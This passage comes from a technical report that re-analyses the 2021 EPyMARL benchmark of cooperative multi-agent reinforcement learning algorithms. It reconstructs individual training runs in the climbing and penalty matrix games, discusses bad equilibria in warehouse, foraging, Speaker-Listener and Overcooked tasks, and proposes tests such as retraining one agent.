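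If five agents with ten actions each act in a fixed order and each sees all earlier choices, the last agent needs a reply to 10,000 combinations in every state. A sparser graph reduces this number, which is the reason for using one. The theorem also assumes exact values, which leaves out the problem of exploration. Agent 2 can learn the right reply to row 3 only if agent 1 tries row 3 often enough, and early in training those attempts mostly bring a penalty of 30.

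*Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. Its algorithm updates the agents one after another and converges to the globally optimal policy at a sublinear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks more slowly than by a fixed percentage per iteration. The decisive assumption is that each agent's policy can depend on the actions of those before it in the order. Updating in sequence is not enough, since the agents of Kuba and colleagues also update in sequence and can stop at 7. A chain of policies that depend on earlier actions can represent any joint behaviour, including correlated choices, so the team in effect learns as a single controller would.

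The agents do not always need to communicate after training. If every agent observes the full state and the final policies are deterministic, each agent can work out what the earlier ones will do. In the climbing game, agent 2 can just play column 1. If agents have private observations, they have a harder time predicting each other's actions, and removing communication may lower the return.

Zolfimoselo and colleagues assume diminishing returns, which also helps and does not require agents to see each other's actions. But this assumption guarantees only a fraction of the best return, and it does not hold in the climbing game.

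Even a guarantee of the best joint policy applies only to agents that trained together. Garrido-Merchán describes a game with two optimal conventions, in which the agents succeed if both always send 0 or both always send 1. Two training runs can each find an optimal joint policy, but an agent from one run may get nothing when paired with an agent from the other. The same mismatch in the penalty game would incur the penalty $k$. If one run settles on row 1 and column 3 and another on row 3 and column 1, both earn 10, but pairing row 1 from the first run with column 1 from the second yields $k$.

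## What did the 2021 benchmark of Papoudakis and colleagues find?

In the 2021 benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, agents usually missed the best outcome when reaching it required both to take a risk. In the climbing game, most algorithms reached the equilibrium worth 7 per step instead of the one worth 11. In the penalty game, nearly all runs earned 2 per step instead of 10 once the penalty was 25 or larger. The published averages are enough to work out what happened in individual runs, and they show that the highest score in the climbing game almost certainly came from agents that had not yet learned anything.

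### Nine algorithms and 25 tasks

An earlier version, by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared seven algorithms on 17 tasks, with ten seeds for each. The 2021 version compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five seeds. It also adds the matrix games, which a payoff table describes completely. The tasks fall into five groups, and Papoudakis and colleagues name a main difficulty for each:

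| Group | Tasks | Agents | What the agents do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | 6 | 2 | Play the climbing or penalty game | Worse equilibria |
| Multi-Agent Particle Environment | 4 | 2–3 | Move around a plane, sometimes sending signals | Partners that keep changing |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | 5 | 2–10 | Fight a computer-controlled army | Many possible actions |
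| Level-Based Foraging | 7 | 2–4 | Collect food, some of which takes several agents | Coordination |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | 3 | 2–4 | Deliver shelves | Rare rewards |

All 25 tasks are common-reward games, so agents that earn less than the optimum have either settled on a worse equilibrium or not reached any equilibrium.

The benchmark compares IQL, IPPO, MADDPG, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX and three algorithms that have not come up so far. Independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C) is a simpler relative of IPPO that uses each batch of experience for a single update and does not limit the size of that update. MAA2C is the same method with a centralised critic. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradient (COMA) also has a centralised critic, but it judges an agent's action by comparing the value of the joint action with the average value the team would get if that agent drew its action again from its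 policy while the others kept their actions.

The matrix games are the best place to measure a shortfall because the optimum is known exactly. An episode lasts 25 steps, and the agents receive the same constant observation at every step. The highest reward per step is 11 in the climbing game and 10 in the penalty game, so the best returns are 275 and 250. Agents at the worse equilibria get 175 in the climbing game and 50 in the penalty game.

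### Training, tuning and scoring

Four of the nine algorithms (IQL, VDN, QMIX and MADDPG) are off-policy, which means that they store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The other five are on-policy and discard their experience after using it. To compensate, Papoudakis and colleagues gave the on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps. The on-policy algorithms trained for 2.5 million steps in the matrix games, compared with 250,000 for the off-policy ones, and for 20 or 40 million steps in the larger tasks.

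Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each group of tasks, varying settings such as learning rate, network size and exploration schedule. They ran each combination of settings with three seeds on one task from the group, then used the combination with the highest maximum return on every task in that group. They tuned agents that share one network separately from agents with their own networks, so comparisons between the two often involve differences in other settings as well.

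The final comparison consisted of 2,250 training runs (25 tasks, nine algorithms, five seeds, with and without parameter sharing). It took about 139,000 hours of processor time, not counting tuning.

The benchmark reports two scores. The maximum return is the highest average over the five seeds at any point in training, so a brief peak can determine it. The average return covers all evaluations during training, so slow learning lowers it even if the agents later do well. Neither score gives the return at the end of training.

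For their summary graphs, Papoudakis and colleagues rescale the returns in each task:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

Here $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that the tested algorithms achieved. A score of 1 therefore means the best return among the nine algorithms, which may be far below the best possible return. Readers cannot tell from the graph whether all nine settled on bad equilibria.

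### The EPyMARL software

Papoudakis and colleagues released their code as EPyMARL, an extension of the earlier library PyMARL. According to *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, PyMARL worked only with the StarCraft tasks and did not let users change many details of the algorithms, such as whether all agents shared one network. EPyMARL made these details configurable, added five algorithms (IA2C, IPPO, MADDPG, MAA2C and MAPPO) and included a script for tuning.

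Researchers still use and extend the code. *EPyMARL 2.0* describes an update that replaced an outdated interface and kept support for a library of matrix games. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) extends the code in a package called PyMARLzoo+, which adds cooperative tasks, including some in which the agents observe images.

Results from different versions are not always on the same scale. In a copy of the documentation on ecosyste.ms, the example command for the penalty game sets the episode length to one step, which makes the best return 10 instead of 250.

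### Results in the matrix games

The table gives the maximum returns for the climbing game and for the penalty game with $k = -25$:

| Algorithm | Climbing, shared network | Climbing, separate networks | Penalty −25, shared network | Penalty −25, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 195 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| IA2C | 175 | 175 | 50 | 50 |
| IPPO | 175 | 175 | 50 | 90 |
| MADDPG | 170 | 170 | 50 | 90 |
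| COMA | 185 | 195 | 50 | 50 |
| MAA2C | 175 | 175 | 50 | 130 |
| MAPPO | 175 | 175 | 50 | 90 |
| VDN | 175 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| QMIX | 175 | 155 | 50 | 50 |
| **Best possible** | 275 | 275 | 250 | 250 |

Without a penalty ($k = 0$), all nine algorithms reach the full return of about 250 in the penalty game, with or without parameter sharing. At −25, the next value Papoudakis and colleagues tested, all but a few runs drop to about 50. At −50, −75 and −100, all nine algorithms score about 50 in both settings.

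### Working out individual runs

Papoudakis and colleagues report an average and a spread for each set of five runs. In the matrix games, these two figures are often enough to work out the five individual returns, because agents that repeat one joint action for a whole episode must earn exactly 25 times one of the payoffs in the table. The individual results below, and the explanations based on them, are this report's own inferences from the published figures.

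The benchmark labels its spreads as 95% confidence intervals. A common approximation to such an interval is two standard errors on either side of the average. If $D$ is the sum of the squared differences between the five returns and their average, two standard errors are

$$2 \times \frac{\sqrt{D/4}}{\sqrt{5}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{5}}$$

The right-hand side is also the standard deviation of the five returns when they are treated as a complete set. With exactly five runs, the two quantities are the same, so it does not matter which one the researchers computed.

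MAA2C's result in the penalty game with separate networks is 130 ± 97.98. Two runs at 250 and three at 50 have exactly this average and spread, and no other combination of payoffs does. None of the five runs earned anything close to 130. The same method gives the other mixed results:

| Algorithm and setting | Published result | Returns of the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| MAA2C, penalty −25, separate | 130 ± 97.98 | 250, 250, 50, 50, 50 |
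| IPPO and MAPPO, penalty −25, separate | 90 ± 80 | 250, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| COMA, climbing, shared | 185 ± 48.99 | 275, 175, 175, 175, 125 |
| COMA, climbing, separate | 195 ± 40 | 275, 175, 175, 175, 175 |
| MADDPG, climbing, both settings | 170 ± 10 | 175, 175, 175, 175, 150 |
| QMIX, climbing, separate | 155 ± 10 | 175, 150, 150, 150, 150 |
| IQL, climbing, shared | 195 ± 67.82 | 275, 275, 175, 125, 125 |
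| VDN and QMIX, climbing, shared | 175 ± 54.77 | 275, 175, 175, 125, 125 |

MADDPG's result in the penalty game with separate networks, 89.99 ± 80.01, also fits one run at about 250 and four at about 50.

These returns come from the evaluation with the highest average, so the table alone doesn't show whether agents stayed at the optimum. For MAA2C in the penalty game, the return averaged over all of training is 125.90, close to the maximum of 130, so its two successful runs must have reached the optimum early and stayed there. The same is true of the successful runs of IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG in that game, and of COMA in the climbing game, but not of IQL, VDN and QMIX.

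### High scores from untrained agents

In the benchmark's main table, IQL with a shared network has the highest score of the nine algorithms in the climbing game, 195. But its average return over all of training is only 134.65. That average would have been much higher if two of its five runs had stayed at 275.

The figures for VDN and QMIX show what happened. Both have a maximum of 175 with a shared network but an average return of 125.50. Papoudakis and colleagues describe 100 evaluations at regular intervals. If there was also one at the start, before any training, the total is 101. A single evaluation at 175 followed by 100 evaluations at 125 gives

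$$\frac{175 + 100 \times 125}{101} = 125.50$$

The published spread of the average return, 0.54, also fits, since 54.77 divided by 101 is 0.54. So VDN and QMIX averaged 175 in just one evaluation and spent the rest of training at the cell worth 5, which is not an equilibrium.

That evaluation was most likely the one before training, because VDN and QMIX have the same five returns in it. Two algorithms that start from the same seeds and the same kind of network would behave identically before their first update, but VDN and QMIX learn differently, so they would probably behave differently afterwards.

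The penalty game gives another check. Suppose that IQL's untrained agents incurred the penalty in four of the five runs and landed on the cell worth 2 in the fifth, and that the trained agents earned 50 at every later evaluation. The average return would then be

$$\frac{1}{101}\left(100 \times 50 + \frac{4 \times 25k + 50}{5}\right)$$

For the four penalties from −25 to −100, this gives 44.65, 39.70, 34.75 and 29.80, which are exactly the published averages. The averages fall as the penalty grows only because they include one evaluation made before the agents had learned anything. IQL's trained agents earned the same return throughout, so the decline is not evidence that IQL learned more slowly under larger penalties.

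In all five of those runs, the two untrained agents chose actions with the same number, such as row 1 and column 1. One would expect this from an untrained shared network, which has not yet learned to treat the two agents differently. These matching choices also explain how untrained agents could do so well in the climbing game. In Claus and Boutilier's original numbering, two agents that choose the same number earn 11, 7 or 5, and never −30. The benchmark's code probably followed that numbering, although the printed payoff table lists the rows in another order.

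The same effect explains an odd entry in the tables. In the penalty game with separate networks, VDN and QMIX have a maximum return of 50 ± 100 but an average return of 50.00 ± 0.99. One run at 250 and four at 0 before training would average 50, exactly what the trained agents earned later. The evaluations before and after training therefore tie for the maximum, and the published spread of 100 comes from the one before training. That evaluation is one of 101, so it adds only 0.99 to the spread of the average return.

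Scores from untrained agents may also have affected the tuning, because Papoudakis and colleagues chose settings by maximum return. They name the tuning task for the four larger groups but not for the matrix games. If they tuned on the climbing game, a lucky score before training could have been higher than any later score, and settings that affect only learning would then have looked equally good.

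### Why IQL stopped at 6

With separate networks, IQL's maximum return in the climbing game was 150 in all five runs, which corresponds to the cell worth 6. IQL's exploration rate fell to 5% within the first 50,000 steps, below the 8.1% threshold, so agent 1 should eventually have switched from row 1 to row 2 and reached the equilibrium worth 7.

The replay buffer probably delayed this switch. It held 5,000 episodes (125,000 steps), half of IQL's training, so the agents' estimates still reflected times when the partner explored much more or preferred a different action.

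A simple model shows how long the delay should be. Assume that an agent's estimate for each action equals the average reward recorded for that action in the buffer. At first agent 1 prefers row 1 and agent 2 prefers column 3, which gives a reward of 5. Let $e_2$ and $e_3$ be agent 1's average exploration rates in the stored steps where agent 2 played columns 2 and 3. Agent 2 moves to column 2 when

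$$6 - \tfrac{35}{3}e_2 > 5 - \tfrac{10}{3}e_3$$

The two rates differ because agent 2 initially plays column 2 only when it explores, so most of its stored experience with column 2 comes from early training, when agent 1 was also exploring heavily. The inequality first holds after about 161,000 steps, when $e_2$ has fallen to about 0.10 and $e_3$ to about 0.06.

The average return for IQL with a shared network, which used the same exploration schedule, matches this prediction. If all five runs were at 125 until four moved to 150 for their last 36 evaluations and the fifth for its last 37, the average return would be 134.65 with a spread of 0.63, both of which agree with the published numbers. With evaluations every 2,500 steps, the move from 5 to 6 would then have happened at around 160,000 steps.

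Agent 1 then has to move from row 1 to row 2. When agent 2 prefers column 2 and explores 5% of the time, row 2 is better than row 1 by only 0.38 per step. In the buffer's older steps, where agent 2 still preferred column 3, row 2 was worse by 5.32. Row 2 looks better only once about 93% of the buffer dates from after agent 2's move. Refilling that much of the buffer takes about 117,000 steps, so agent 1 should switch after roughly 278,000 steps, but training ended at 250,000.

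On this account, IQL would have reached 7 if Papoudakis and colleagues had trained it slightly longer. Running it for 300,000 steps would easily test this. The outcome also shows that a flat reward curve can result from very slow learning, as well as from a bad equilibrium or the lack of one.

Exploration schedules also explain the results of VDN, which uses similar averages. With separate networks, its exploration rate fell over 50,000 steps and its agents reached 6. With a shared network, the rate fell over 200,000 steps, so the buffer still contained a lot of exploratory play at the end, and the agents stayed at 5. The difference in schedules is enough to explain this gap, even if parameter sharing had no effect.

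### How much five runs can show

Excluding scores from untrained agents, COMA is the only algorithm that found the optimum of the climbing game, in one of five runs in each setting. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's estimates of how much an action helped were very noisy, which hurt its performance in many of the larger tasks. The same noise might occasionally move agents away from the path that leads to 7, but two successful runs are not enough to establish this.

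An algorithm that reaches the optimum in a third of its runs would fail five times in a row about 13% of the time. An algorithm that failed in all five runs might therefore succeed with other seeds, and a 2023 rerun of these games partly disagreed with the benchmark. The published intervals are also too narrow for five runs, and correcting for the small sample makes them about 39% wider. The corrected interval for MAA2C's result of 130 would extend from −6 to 266, although every run that settles on one of the game's equilibria earns either 50 or 250.

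More runs of the matrix games would have been feasible. Simulating 10,000 steps takes about 0.08 seconds on a personal computer, so even the longest run needs about 20 seconds of simulation. Training the networks takes additional time, but the matrix games still need far less compute than the StarCraft tasks.

The small samples matter most for comparisons between algorithms. In the penalty game at −25 with separate networks, MAA2C, which has a centralised critic, reached the optimum in two of its five runs, while IA2C, which doesn't, reached it in none. This is only weak evidence that a centralised critic helps. If the choice of algorithm made no difference and two of the ten runs succeeded, both would be MAA2C runs about 22% of the time. The tuning also gave the two algorithms different learning rates, network sizes and entropy bonuses, so the critic wasn't the only difference between them.

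IPPO and MAPPO allow a better comparison, because the tuning gave them the same settings in the matrix games. Their average returns are almost identical:

| Game and setting | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, shared network | 170.70 | 170.76 |
| Climbing, separate networks | 171.68 | 171.62 |
| Penalty −25, separate networks | 88.05 | 88.06 |
| Penalty −100, separate networks | 43.89 | 43.90 |

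This fits the theoretical result that a centralised critic leaves the average policy update unchanged. The agents' observations in these games are constant, so MAPPO's critic has no additional information. The figures are so close that the two algorithms' successful runs at −25 probably started from the same seed, which would make them evidence of only one lucky starting point.

### The missing penalties

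Papoudakis and colleagues expected the penalty game to become harder as the penalty grew, but their results hardly vary among the four nonzero penalties. At −50, −75 and −100, none of the 270 runs stayed at the optimum. These three versions make up an eighth of the benchmark's tasks but do not distinguish between any of the algorithms.

All four penalties are well beyond −8, the point where the safe action starts to earn more on average against a random partner. Testing penalties such as −4, −8, −12 and −16 would show how quickly each algorithm's success rate falls, and whether some algorithms tolerate larger penalties than others. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, success declined gradually as the penalty grew.

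The few successes at −25 suggest that deep learning agents' success rate also declines gradually as the penalty grows. Five of the 45 runs with separate networks found the optimum at this penalty: two with MAA2C and one each with IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG. An agent's starting policy is never perfectly uniform, and a favourable imbalance can be enough to lead the agents to the optimum. For example, if agent 2 plays column 2 a third of the time, row 1 becomes agent 1's best action at $k = -25$ when agent 2 plays column 3 at least 50% of the time and column 1 at most 17%. At $k = -100$, agent 2 would have to play column 3 about 61% of the time. Larger penalties require a stronger imbalance, which random starting policies and early updates are less likely to produce.

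### Does parameter sharing make the penalty game harder?

All five successes at −25 came from agents with separate networks. None of the 45 runs with a shared network succeeded. Papoudakis and colleagues also report that parameter sharing raised returns on average in every group of tasks except the matrix games.

The penalty game is hard for a shared network because its two best outcomes require the agents to choose different actions (row 1 with column 3, or row 3 with column 1). Sharing does not rule these outcomes out, since all nine algorithms reached them when there was no penalty.

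Sharing parameters could still make the best outcomes harder to reach by giving both agents similar starting policies. If both lean towards their third action, agent 1 does better by moving to row 1 and agent 2 does better by moving to column 1. If both move, they incur the penalty again. With separate networks, agent 1 might lean towards row 1 while agent 2 leans towards column 3, and each then has a reason to choose that action more often. Without a penalty, the agents can keep missing the best outcomes until their policies diverge, but with a large penalty the safe action soon looks better.

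IQL's results before training support the first part of this explanation. With a shared network, the two agents chose the same action in all five runs of the penalty game. With separate networks, the average return of 49.70 is consistent with two runs at the cell worth 2 and three at cells worth 0, where the agents' actions differ. This effect matters less for IQL, which starts by choosing every action at random, than for policy-gradient algorithms, whose first actions come directly from the network.

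The evidence that sharing reduced the number of successes is weaker. If sharing had no effect and the runs were independent, all five successes would occur in runs with separate networks about 3% of the time. If the IPPO and MAPPO successes count as one because they came from the same seed, the figure is about 6%. IPPO and MAPPO each used the same matrix-game settings with and without sharing, so tuning cannot explain the difference for them, but each succeeded in only one of five runs without sharing and in none with it.

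## Do larger tasks show the same failure?

Some larger tasks probably show the same failure, but published results rarely prove it. The best possible return is usually unknown, and researchers seldom check whether any single agent could do better by changing its own policy. A low return may therefore come from a bad equilibrium or from agents that have learned very little. The rules of a task often help distinguish the two. For example, if one agent could earn rewards while the others did nothing useful, a team that earns almost nothing has not reached an equilibrium.

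Where no source is named, the diagnoses below are inferences from the rules of each task and the published returns.

### What the scores can hide

Papoudakis and colleagues tested their nine algorithms on 19 tasks besides the matrix games. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested eleven algorithms on 21 tasks, many of them harder. QMIX, QPLEX, MAA2C, MAPPO, HAPPO and COMA appeared earlier in this report. Of the other five, MAT-DEC uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and EOI, MASER, EMC and CDS add incentives to explore. All the algorithms trained for the same number of steps on each task, between 5 and 100 million depending on the task. They used published or default settings, so some poor results may reflect a lack of tuning.

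Both benchmarks summarise their results with normalised scores, which can hide a failure that all the algorithms share. The extended benchmark includes three kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. The best average score was 487.80 points in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen but 0.13 in Coordination Ring, or less than one soup per hundred episodes if a soup earns the usual 20 points. Under the 2021 formula, both would get a normalised score of 1.

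Foraging is an exception. Its rewards add up to 1 when the agents collect all the food, so readers can see how far each team fell short of the maximum, although agents with a limited view may not be able to reach it.

### Warehouse robots that deliver almost nothing

In the warehouse tasks, the team earns 1 each time a robot delivers a requested shelf. These are the maximum returns in the 2021 benchmark for robots that share a network:

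| Algorithm | Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | Small warehouse, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| IA2C | 8.18 | 26.34 | 6.54 |
| IPPO | 20.22 | 31.82 | 19.78 |
| MADDPG | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| COMA | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| MAA2C | 8.38 | 32.50 | 10.30 |
| MAPPO | 21.16 | 49.42 | 27.00 |
| VDN | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The five algorithms with returns near zero failed to learn the task rather than settling on a bad equilibrium. Four QMIX robots in the tiny warehouse made about one delivery every three episodes. A robot can make a delivery without help, so if one of the four learned to fetch shelves while the rest carried on as before, the return would rise, unless the others blocked its way. The possible gain is large, since MAPPO's two robots made more than ten deliveries each per episode in the same warehouse.

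The task is hard to learn because a robot gets no reward until it has found a requested shelf, loaded it and carried it to the goal. It must then put the shelf back before it can fetch another. Random actions rarely complete this sequence. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides.

The extended benchmark partly contradicts this. In a harder four-robot task with half as many requested shelves, QPLEX averaged 11.73 and CDS, which builds on QPLEX, averaged 27.37. More training may explain some of the difference, because the value-based methods had 40 million steps instead of 4 million, but QMIX still scored 0.00.

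The returns of the more successful algorithms are harder to interpret. MAPPO's return of 49.42 means each robot made a delivery about every 40 steps, but the benchmark gives no optimum to compare this with. The returns alone also cannot show whether IA2C's robots, with a return of 26.34, had reached an equilibrium.

### Food that nobody can lift alone

In the foraging task, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each food item has a level, and a group can lift an item if the agents' levels add up to at least the item's level. In the cooperative-only version, every agent has to lift at the same time.

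Doing nothing is an equilibrium of this version. If the other agents never lift, the remaining agent gets no reward whatever it does. With three or more agents, even two that change their policies together cannot gain. The team gets 0 at this equilibrium but would get 1 by collecting all the food.

Seven of the nine algorithms in the 2021 benchmark scored at least 0.96 on the cooperative-only task with two agents that could see the whole grid. Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any algorithm to learn the task with three or more agents. One reason is that random play rarely succeeds. Each agent has six actions, so even when all of them are next to the same item, two random agents both try to lift it once every 36 steps on average, and three do so once every 216.

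This equilibrium differs from the safe one in the penalty game, where an agent that takes a risk alone loses reward. Here an agent that tries to lift alone loses nothing, so its rewards neither encourage nor discourage further attempts. The team has failed to learn, and it may also be at a bad equilibrium, though this is strictly true only if an agent's teammates never lift. If they sometimes lift at random, the agent could gain a little by waiting next to food and lifting at every step.

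Some algorithms have since done better, if the extended benchmark used the same rule. It describes foraging as requiring all the agents to collect an item simultaneously, and its many scores of exactly zero suggest that agents could not score alone. In its three-agent tasks, results depended heavily on the size of the grid:

| Grid | Best average return | Algorithms that averaged 0.00 |
|---|---|---|
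| 8 × 8 | 0.98 (MAA2C) | 6 of 11 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.60 (QPLEX) | 6 of 11 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.08 (QMIX) | 10 of 11 |

The agents could see two squares in each direction on the first two grids and four on the third.

QPLEX scored 0.60 ± 0.49 on the middle grid. If 0.49 is a standard deviation, three runs at 1 and two at 0 would give this result. On this reading, QPLEX either solved the task completely or earned nothing, depending on the seed. This resembles the split between 250 and 50 in the penalty game and is some of the best evidence that larger tasks also have a good and a bad outcome that can both persist. However, the runs at 0 might have succeeded with more training.

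Ordinary foraging may have a milder form of the problem. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that heading for nearby food and trying to pick it up can be a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve. When an item takes several agents to collect, no agent gains by going to it alone. This might explain why IPPO and MAPPO had returns of 0.70 and 0.72 in a three-agent task where MAA2C had 0.96, but those two may also not have finished learning.

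### A speaker whose messages go unheard

In Speaker-Listener, the speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal but cannot move. The listener can move but does not know the goal. At each step, both get a reward of minus the listener's distance from the goal, so a return closer to zero is better. To do well, the agents have to agree on what three messages mean.

Papoudakis and colleagues mention a local optimum with returns of around −17. They don't describe the behaviour behind it, but the listener may well be ignoring the messages and waiting somewhere between the landmarks. That would be what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker gains nothing by making its messages informative because the listener ignores them, and the listener gains nothing by paying attention because the messages contain no information.

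If −17 is the best a listener can do without useful messages, MAPPO and MAA2C must have learned to use such messages to reach about −10.7. VDN's −15.95 and IQL's −18.36 are close to the local optimum, although an average over five seeds can mix successful and unsuccessful runs. COMA scored −30.40, which is worse than its listener would have done by ignoring the speaker and going to the middle, so its agents had not reached even the bad equilibrium.

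### When more agents make the results worse

The extended benchmark found that value decomposition tended to produce suboptimal policies as the number of agents grew. In Spread, for example, agents try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. QPLEX had the best return of the eleven algorithms with four agents (−767) and the worst with eight (−13,260), while MAPPO's return fell from −971 to −5,926. In Pressure Plate, where agents stand on plates to open doors for one another, QMIX's return fell from −211 with four agents to −3,462 with six, and MAPPO's from −136 to −494.

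A suboptimal policy need not be an equilibrium, and in Spread a team that leaves landmarks uncovered usually isn't at one. The team's reward depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent. Suppose that the agents have stopped moving and at least one landmark is uncovered. There are two possibilities:

- Some agent is not the nearest one to any landmark. It can move to the uncovered landmark without making any other distance longer.
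- Every agent is the nearest one to exactly one landmark. At least one of them has not reached its landmark and can move closer.

In both cases, one agent can raise the reward alone if it avoids collisions and the others stay where they are. Spread can still have bad equilibria in which agents take unnecessarily long routes. For example, two agents may each head for the landmark closer to the other agent. If only one changes course, both go to the same landmark and leave the second one uncovered. These equilibria do not explain why agents stop without covering the landmarks.

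### Overcooked and the choice of equilibrium

In the three Overcooked kitchens of the extended benchmark, one agent can fetch onions, fill the pot and deliver the soup alone if its partner stays out of the way. Returns near zero are therefore a failure to learn, as in the warehouse. One example is MAPPO's return of 0.30 in Asymmetric Advantages, where each agent has its own part of the kitchen. Another is Coordination Ring, where all ten algorithms with reported results fail.

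Averages again hide large differences between runs. In the kitchen called Cramped Room, CDS scored 186.67 ± 133.00, which exactly matches the mean and standard deviation of three runs with returns of 300, 260 and 0. QPLEX scored 86.67 ± 122.57, which matches returns of 260, 0 and 0. The paper describes five seeds per result, although both scores fit three.

In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the agents, so one has to pass ingredients to the other, and doing nothing is an equilibrium. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, trained agents there with IPPO and four variants, using 25 seeds for each. The median return was zero for every method. The variant with the highest average, 4.77, had one run that reached 117, while its other 24 runs averaged about 0.09. With five seeds instead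 of 25, they would probably have missed that run, and the ranking of the methods could have changed.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor play in Cramped Room to equilibrium selection. One of the paper's algorithms estimates the value of every joint action at each step, then computes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. It learned more slowly and ended with lower returns than the alternatives, which compute a smoothed equilibrium where agents favour better actions but never choose them with certainty. With enough smoothing, each payoff table has only one such equilibrium.

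Their explanation starts from a game in which two agents receive 1 if they both choose the first action, $\alpha$ if they both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A rule that selects the better equilibrium switches from one to the other when $\alpha$ passes 1, so if the true value is close to 1, a tiny estimation error can reverse the selection. In the kitchen, agents might begin with one division of labour and switch to another before the soup is ready. Each choice could be an equilibrium of that step's payoff table even if the resulting policy was not an equilibrium of the whole task. This would differ from the climbing game, where agents settle on one bad equilibrium.

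The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because smoothing also changes how agents explore. The paper also lists only one seed for Overcooked and describes the returns inconsistently, as notably lower in the text but as similar or slightly lower in a figure caption. A more direct test would record how often the selected equilibrium changed during an episode, then rerun the algorithm with a rule that kept the selection consistent.

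The same paper includes a task whose outcome is much easier to identify. Two agents on a nine-by-nine grid each pick up a stag or a hare and then meet to receive a payoff. Two stags give each agent 4, two hares give each 2, and a mismatch gives 0 to the agent with the stag and 2 to the other. Gonzales and colleagues recorded the share of meetings of each kind. Some settings of their algorithm led to stags and team returns near 60, while others led to hares and returns near 20. Based on the payoffs alone, neither choice is risk-dominant, since an agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2. But the hares are close to the starting points and the stags are in the corners, which makes the hare the safer choice.

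### Measures other than return

A high return can also hide coordination problems. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared MAPPO and IQL in a two-agent foraging task where both collected nearly all the food, with returns of 0.984 and 0.994. However, MAPPO's rate of failed attempts to lift food was 0.532, while IQL's was 0.188, and IQL collected food faster. A low failure rate isn't enough to show good coordination either, because agents can avoid failed lifts by never trying to lift. In some settings, QMIX had few failed lifts but completed little of the task.

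Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions from which trained agents do badly. They define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent acting poorly on its own, and acknowledge that reward alone cannot separate the two. Their method compares the agents' estimates of their upcoming return and runs an episode only if the estimates differ by more than a set amount.

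The method worked well in Speaker-Listener with separately trained agents when combined with a search for difficult starting positions. About 23% of the episodes it selected counted as failures, compared with 5% of randomly chosen ones.

However, this method would probably miss a bad equilibrium. In this comparison, Gross and colleagues count a return as a failure if it is in roughly the lowest 5% of the same team's returns under random testing. A team that always performs equally poorly is therefore judged only against its own poor returns. Agents at a bad equilibrium may also agree about what to expect. Two agents that have settled on 7 in the climbing game will both correctly predict 7, so there is no disagreement to detect.

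### Retraining one agent

A more direct test is to freeze the policies of all the agents but one and retrain that agent. The improvement in its return is an estimate of how much it could gain by changing its policy alone. Researchers would repeat this for each agent, then compare the team's original return with the best return that any method has achieved under the same rules and observations. In a common-reward task, the results have these meanings:

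| Retraining one agent raises the return | A better joint policy is known | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Not an equilibrium |
| No | Yes | Probably a bad equilibrium |
| No | No | Possibly an equilibrium, and possibly the best one |

The better joint policy does not have to be an equilibrium. The optimal joint policy is at least as good, and in a common-reward game it is always an equilibrium.

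In the climbing game, this test would distinguish agents that stopped at a reward of 6 from those that stopped at 7. Retraining agent 1 would raise the reward at 6, but retraining either agent alone would not raise it at 7.

A clear gain from retraining one agent is strong evidence that the team was not at an equilibrium, but the absence of a gain is weaker evidence that it was, because the retrained agent may also fail to learn. A QMIX robot that never discovered how to deliver a shelf might not discover it during retraining either. Researchers should therefore retrain with several seeds and an algorithm known to work in the task. They could also replace one QMIX robot with a trained MAPPO robot, which requires no new training. If deliveries rise, the original team was not at an equilibrium. A simple hand-written policy, such as a listener that always goes to the middle, could serve the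 same purpose.

If the agents share a network, the retrained agent needs its own copy so that its updates don't change the others. In cooperative-only foraging, retraining one agent among idle partners would gain nothing, even if the team had just never discovered how to lift food. That setting therefore also needs a test that retrains all the agents together from the same policies, with more exploration, which would show whether the original training had stopped too early.

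Comparing what agents learn with the optimum is easiest in tasks whose equilibria are known in advance. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) provides twenty stateful mixed-motive games whose equilibria researchers can derive exactly or compute numerically. With similar common-reward tasks, researchers could see which equilibrium the agents had reached and how far it fell short of the optimum.

Testing every robot in five four-robot warehouse teams by retraining it would take 20 runs. At the simulation speed that Papoudakis and colleagues report, 40 million steps take about nine hours, so the 20 runs would need about 180 hours of simulation, plus the time to train the networks. The total would still be a small fraction of the processor time that the original benchmark took.

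## Can learners be steered to the better equilibrium?

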